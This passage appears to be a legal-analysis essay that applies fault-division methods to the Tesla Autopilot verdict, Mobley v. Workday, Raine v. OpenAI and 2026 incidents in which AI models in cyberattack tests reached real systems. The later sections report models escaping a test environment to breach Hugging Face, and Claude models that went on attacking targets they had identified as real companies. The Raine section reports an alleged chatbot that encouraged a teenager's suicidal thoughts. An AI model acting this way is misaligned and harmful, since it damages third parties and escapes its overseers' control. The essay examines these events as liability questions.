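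In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* reports that the jury found both a defect in the car and McGee's negligence to be legal causes of the harm. The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33 percent share of that is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

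McGee had already settled with the victims. In Florida, each party at fault usually pays only its own share of the damages (several liability), so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of the $129 million.

If the crash needed both faults, the plain Shapley value gives each party half, or $64.5 million. The jury's split then implies that it weighed McGee's fault about twice as heavily as Tesla's. But the jurors could also have reached that split by judging the two equally at fault and believing that a properly designed car would have had only a two-in-three chance of preventing the crash. McGee would then bear a third of the loss alone and half of the rest, or two thirds in total.

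| Assumption | Tesla's share | Compensation from Tesla ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults necessary, equally serious | 50% | 64.5 |
| Both faults necessary, McGee's twice as serious | 33% | 43 |
| A better design works two times in three, faults equally serious | 33% | 43 |
| A careful carmaker's 2019 car would have crashed too | 0% | 0 |

Courts normally ask only whether a better design would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so the jurors were not supposed to reason as in the third row. But they did not have to explain their percentages, and the verdict form does not show which reasoning they used. This is Edelman's puzzle about what juries compare, in a case where tens of millions of dollars were at stake.

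### What should a 2019 car have done?

The last row of the table is close to Tesla's position. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla said McGee was solely to blame and denied that the car was defective. Judge Beth Bloom rejected that position in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

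Business groups have filed the most detailed argument about the baseline for judging the car's design. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the victims' lawyers said the car lacked three things: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for objects beside the road could cause other crashes if a car stopped for a danger that wasn't there. Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made it.

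This is the dispute between D and P over how good a careful developer's model would have been. Other carmakers' practices are only evidence of what was reasonable, though. Tesla knew where it had designed Autopilot to be used, and could perhaps have kept drivers from using it elsewhere even if no competitor did.

The argument also leaves out Tesla's advertising. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video, staged by Tesla, that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. If more honest advertising would have kept McGee's eyes on the road, Tesla could have prevented the crash without any new technology. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* takes roughly this view, arguing that McGee trusted Autopilot because of how Tesla had promoted it. Tesla answered at trial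 that it had always required drivers to pay attention.

The evidence was also in dispute. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. Hanson Bridgett notes that the court had also criticized those lawyers for taking statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, out of context.

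### Why the victim and the cap matter

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. So the same division of fault that cost Tesla $42.6 million in compensation for harm to bystanders might have cost it nothing if McGee, the driver, had been the one hurt.

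Tesla won two state trials in 2023, both over harm to people in the car. In one, jurors told Reuters that Tesla had warned drivers about its system and that a distracted driver was to blame. In the other, the jury considered only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, according to Carrier Management. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, thought juries still saw the human in the driver's seat as ultimately responsible. The Miami verdict suggests that this was never a fixed rule, but the three juries considered different facts and questions.

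Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so they are not included when the loss is divided. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive award to three times the "net" compensatory damages.

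The word "net" makes the limit on punitive damages depend on Tesla's percentage of fault. The limit is three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, or about $128 million. If the jury had split the fault equally, it would have been $193.5 million. Each additional percentage point of fault would cost Tesla $1.3 million in compensation and raise the limit by $3.9 million. A company in that position has good reason to contest even a few points, including when the victims have already settled with everyone else.

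### Mobley v. Workday

Tesla built the car and sold it under its own name, but in hiring, one company usually makes the software and another uses it to turn people away. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

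Workday argued that it does not make hiring decisions, because its customers set the criteria and choose whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of Mobley's case against Workday continue. She reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, so Workday could be liable as their agent. One rejection had come at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley applied, which made it plausible that no person had looked at the application.

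In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period at issue. These rulings decided who could sue whom. They did not find that the software discriminated or assign percentages of blame.

A harm table shows why the choice of defendant matters. Suppose that biased software cost an applicant $90,000 in wages, and that 100 employers used it without checking the results, each of which would otherwise have hired the applicant. The loss required carelessness by the vendor and all 100 employers, since a single job offer would have prevented it. The plain Shapley value assigns each of the 101 parties about $891. The vendor would pay no more than an employer that rejected one person, even though its software was involved in every rejection.

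That result looks wrong, and counting the employers as one group, as the Owen value does, fixes it. The vendor then pays $45,000 and each employer $450. Treating each rejection as a separate lost chance worth $900 gives the same result, because the vendor pays half of each. The method of division matters more than the facts here, which is unusual, since it changes the vendor's bill by a factor of fifty for the same software and the same rejections.

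Even under the better division, no applicant would sue 100 employers for $450 each. Suing the vendor is practical only if the law treats it as a party, which is why the ruling on agency mattered more than any formula. Some of the employers would also have turned the applicant down for lawful reasons and would drop out of the table, but someone would have to go through the applications one by one to identify them.

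### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. OpenAI both developed and deployed ChatGPT, and the person harmed was its user. The Raines allege that ChatGPT, in which Adam had confided for months, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from talking to his parents. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before releasing the model, and that its monitoring repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but no one acted on them.

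In the answer it filed that November, OpenAI argued that the chatbot did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years, had found harmful information elsewhere, and had reached out to people who did not respond. It said he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else".

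These arguments would affect a harm table differently. Nobody's carelessness caused Adam's earlier suffering, so it is part of the circumstances in which a court judges everyone's conduct. It helps OpenAI only to the extent that he would probably have died even if the chatbot had responded with proper care. It could also count against OpenAI if the conversations made the danger clear.

The other sources of information raise the problem of overdetermination. If one of them would have been enough without ChatGPT, OpenAI can argue that its conduct made no difference, just as Rosaria can point to Vincenzo's fire. The people who did not respond could become additional parties, and OpenAI's share would shrink if they had been careless. But OpenAI would have to show that they were, and people often miss signs of distress without being careless.

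The misuse argument is the only one that puts fault on Adam, and breaking a term of use is weak evidence of fault. The term shows that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of use, and it does little to prevent it because a teenager in crisis is unlikely to read it. Courts have sometimes refused to count self-harm against a patient when the defendant's duty was to prevent it. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a case about hospital care. It is far less settled whether a chatbot company owes its users anything like a hospital's duty, and OpenAI could fairly reply that it never took Adam on as a patient.

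Unlike the client in the office case, the court has a detailed record. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. But neither the transcripts nor a replay can show how Adam would have responded to a more careful model, and the most important entry in the table depends on that.

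No court has yet divided the fault. A California judge has grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT (Superior Court of California, 2026). In July 2026 there were about two dozen such cases, and lawyers expected the number to reach at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the cases (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Four more suits followed in October.

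Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated cases, so a court may eventually have to divide a share of the blame between it and OpenAI, but the court has more basic questions to answer first. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the Raine court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the product was defective, or whether it caused the death. A similar Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court reached those questions.

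### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. No user took part in the accident. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) puts the intrusion at about 17,000 actions in under two days.

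Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, before anyone had said publicly whose system it was. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue had suspected a leading AI lab. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

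OpenAI was both the developer and the tester, and Hugging Face was the affected firm. Unless Hugging Face's own security was careless, the harm table has only one careless party and there is nothing to divide. OpenAI's slowness to notice would matter for fault, and perhaps for punishment, but it would not move any money from one party to another. A supplier whose software failed to contain the models could become a second party, but if nobody could reasonably have known of the weakness, the supplier was not careless and its share would be zero.

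### Anthropic, its testing partner and three other firms

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs had reached the real systems of three organizations, the earliest in April. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

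Anthropic had hired a company called Irregular to provide test environments. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, internet access was on. The models were looking for a piece of hidden information, as the exercise required, and mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

Anthropic says that either it or its partner could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the connections beforehand or reviewing the records more thoroughly. The affected organizations had weak protection, and the models got in with basic techniques.

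The three models also behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified the target as a real company in all four of its runs and did not stop the attack on that basis. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where its action would be wrong, and then concluded that it was still in a simulation. It ended up harming a security company that it had not been targeting.
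- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Suppose one of these intrusions had cost a firm $90,000, with $30,000 lost before the model identified the target as real and $60,000 after. Suppose also that proper care by Anthropic, Irregular or the firm alone would have prevented the whole loss, and that a careful model would have stopped as soon as it identified the target as real.

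| Part of the loss | Anthropic ($ thousands) | Irregular | Affected firm | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model identified the target as real | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 |

If the model's share passes to its maker, Anthropic pays $40,000. If the model had stopped at once, the loss would be only $30,000 and Anthropic would pay $10,000. This difference gives developers a useful incentive to train models to stop in time. It is also a reason to keep the model's written reasoning, since which row applies depends on when the model identified the target.

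The affected firm's $25,000 share is the hardest figure to accept. Courts are often reluctant to reduce a careless victim's damages when the wrongdoer acted on purpose, as when a burglar robs a shop with a poor lock. But no person meant to attack these firms, so a court might treat the case more like an ordinary accident, in which a victim's carelessness counts, and could give the firm a low weight. With a weight of 1 for the firm and 2 for everyone else, the firm would bear about $14,600.

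Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for engineers, since waiting for a partner to fix a shared problem can cause long delays, but it doesn't determine who should pay. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and its contract with Anthropic may specify which of them had to check the connection. If that was Irregular's job, Irregular would bear more of the blame, though Anthropic could still have tested the connection itself.

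Most of these facts come from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. It calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. It also reports that the affected firms were badly protected, which would reduce its share of any damages. Anthropic published all this voluntarily, which counts in its favor, but a court would want the transcripts. Anthropic planned to give them to METR, an independent evaluator, for review.

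The comparison between models is also weak evidence. Anthropic says the three incidents were not a controlled experiment and that it would need more tests to be confident that newer models behave better. The models faced different tasks and targets. Measuring how much Opus 4.7's failure to stop added to the loss would require replaying the same task with all three models.

### Crime, negligence and strict liability

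Lawyers disagree more about what kind of wrong the July incidents were than about who caused them. Cohen and colleagues at the law firm Ballard Spahr look at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which also lets victims sue for damages. They say no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system does the hacking.

They think a prosecutor could argue that a company was reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and tested it with some connection to the outside. That argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which believed its test had no such connection. But the provision they rely on covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must be intentional. Neither company appears to have meant its models to enter anyone else's systems, which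 looks like a serious obstacle to such a prosecution.

The precedents don't clearly remove the need to show intent. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote update that had unintended effects on a car. Morris and Porsche both released their software on purpose. That differs from a model getting out of a test by accident, unless a court treats the model's own aims as the company's intent.

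Negligence is an easier fit than strict liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would have to show that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo accepts that this is harder while standards for AI safety are still forming, but thinks negligence law can push companies towards better controls.

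Anat Lior, another law professor, tells Axios that a court can sometimes find fault without looking inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that alone may be enough. The same reasoning could help Hugging Face, since a careful company's test model does not normally end up in somebody else's systems. Lior thinks the leading labs should often bear the main responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

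The legal action reported by October 2026 came from states. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to ask about the Hugging Face incident. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, accusing the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits cite the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa added a separate count about testing autonomous agents. These suits may lead to penalties or court orders, but they are not claims by the companies whose systems the models entered. The terms of any private settlements with those companies are not public.

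### What the parties argued about

In most of these cases, the main dispute was over something that has to be settled before anyone can apply a formula.

| Incident | Main dispute | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Whether the company's conduct was criminal, or only its operator's | Who faced punishment, but hardly who paid |
| Benavides v. Tesla | What a careful carmaker would have built and advertised in 2019 | Whether Tesla owes anything |
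| Mobley v. Workday | Whether a software vendor acts as the employers' agent | Whether applicants must pursue employers one at a time |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Whether the chatbot caused the death, and whether its user can be at fault | Whether OpenAI owes anything, and any reduction |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Whether the test was careless, reckless or criminal | Damages, penalties or prosecution |
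| Anthropic and Irregular | Who should have made sure that internet access was off | How the two companies would share any damages |

In the Tesla case, far more money depended on the baseline than on how the jury split the blame, so a lawyer with limited time would focus on the baseline. The jury's two-to-one split lowered the compensation Tesla owed by about $22 million compared with equal shares. Accepting the business groups' baseline would remove the remaining $42.6 million and the $200 million in punitive damages.

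Mobley's case is the exception, because it involves many employers and the result depends heavily on how they are grouped. Other cases with one vendor and thousands of customers would have the same problem, and AI products are often sold that way.

Public cases may also make the formula look less important than it is. Uber, McGee and Character Technologies all settled, and companies that share liability usually negotiate in private or follow a contract. If Anthropic and Irregular ever disagree over whether the split should be equal or two to one, that argument will probably be private too.
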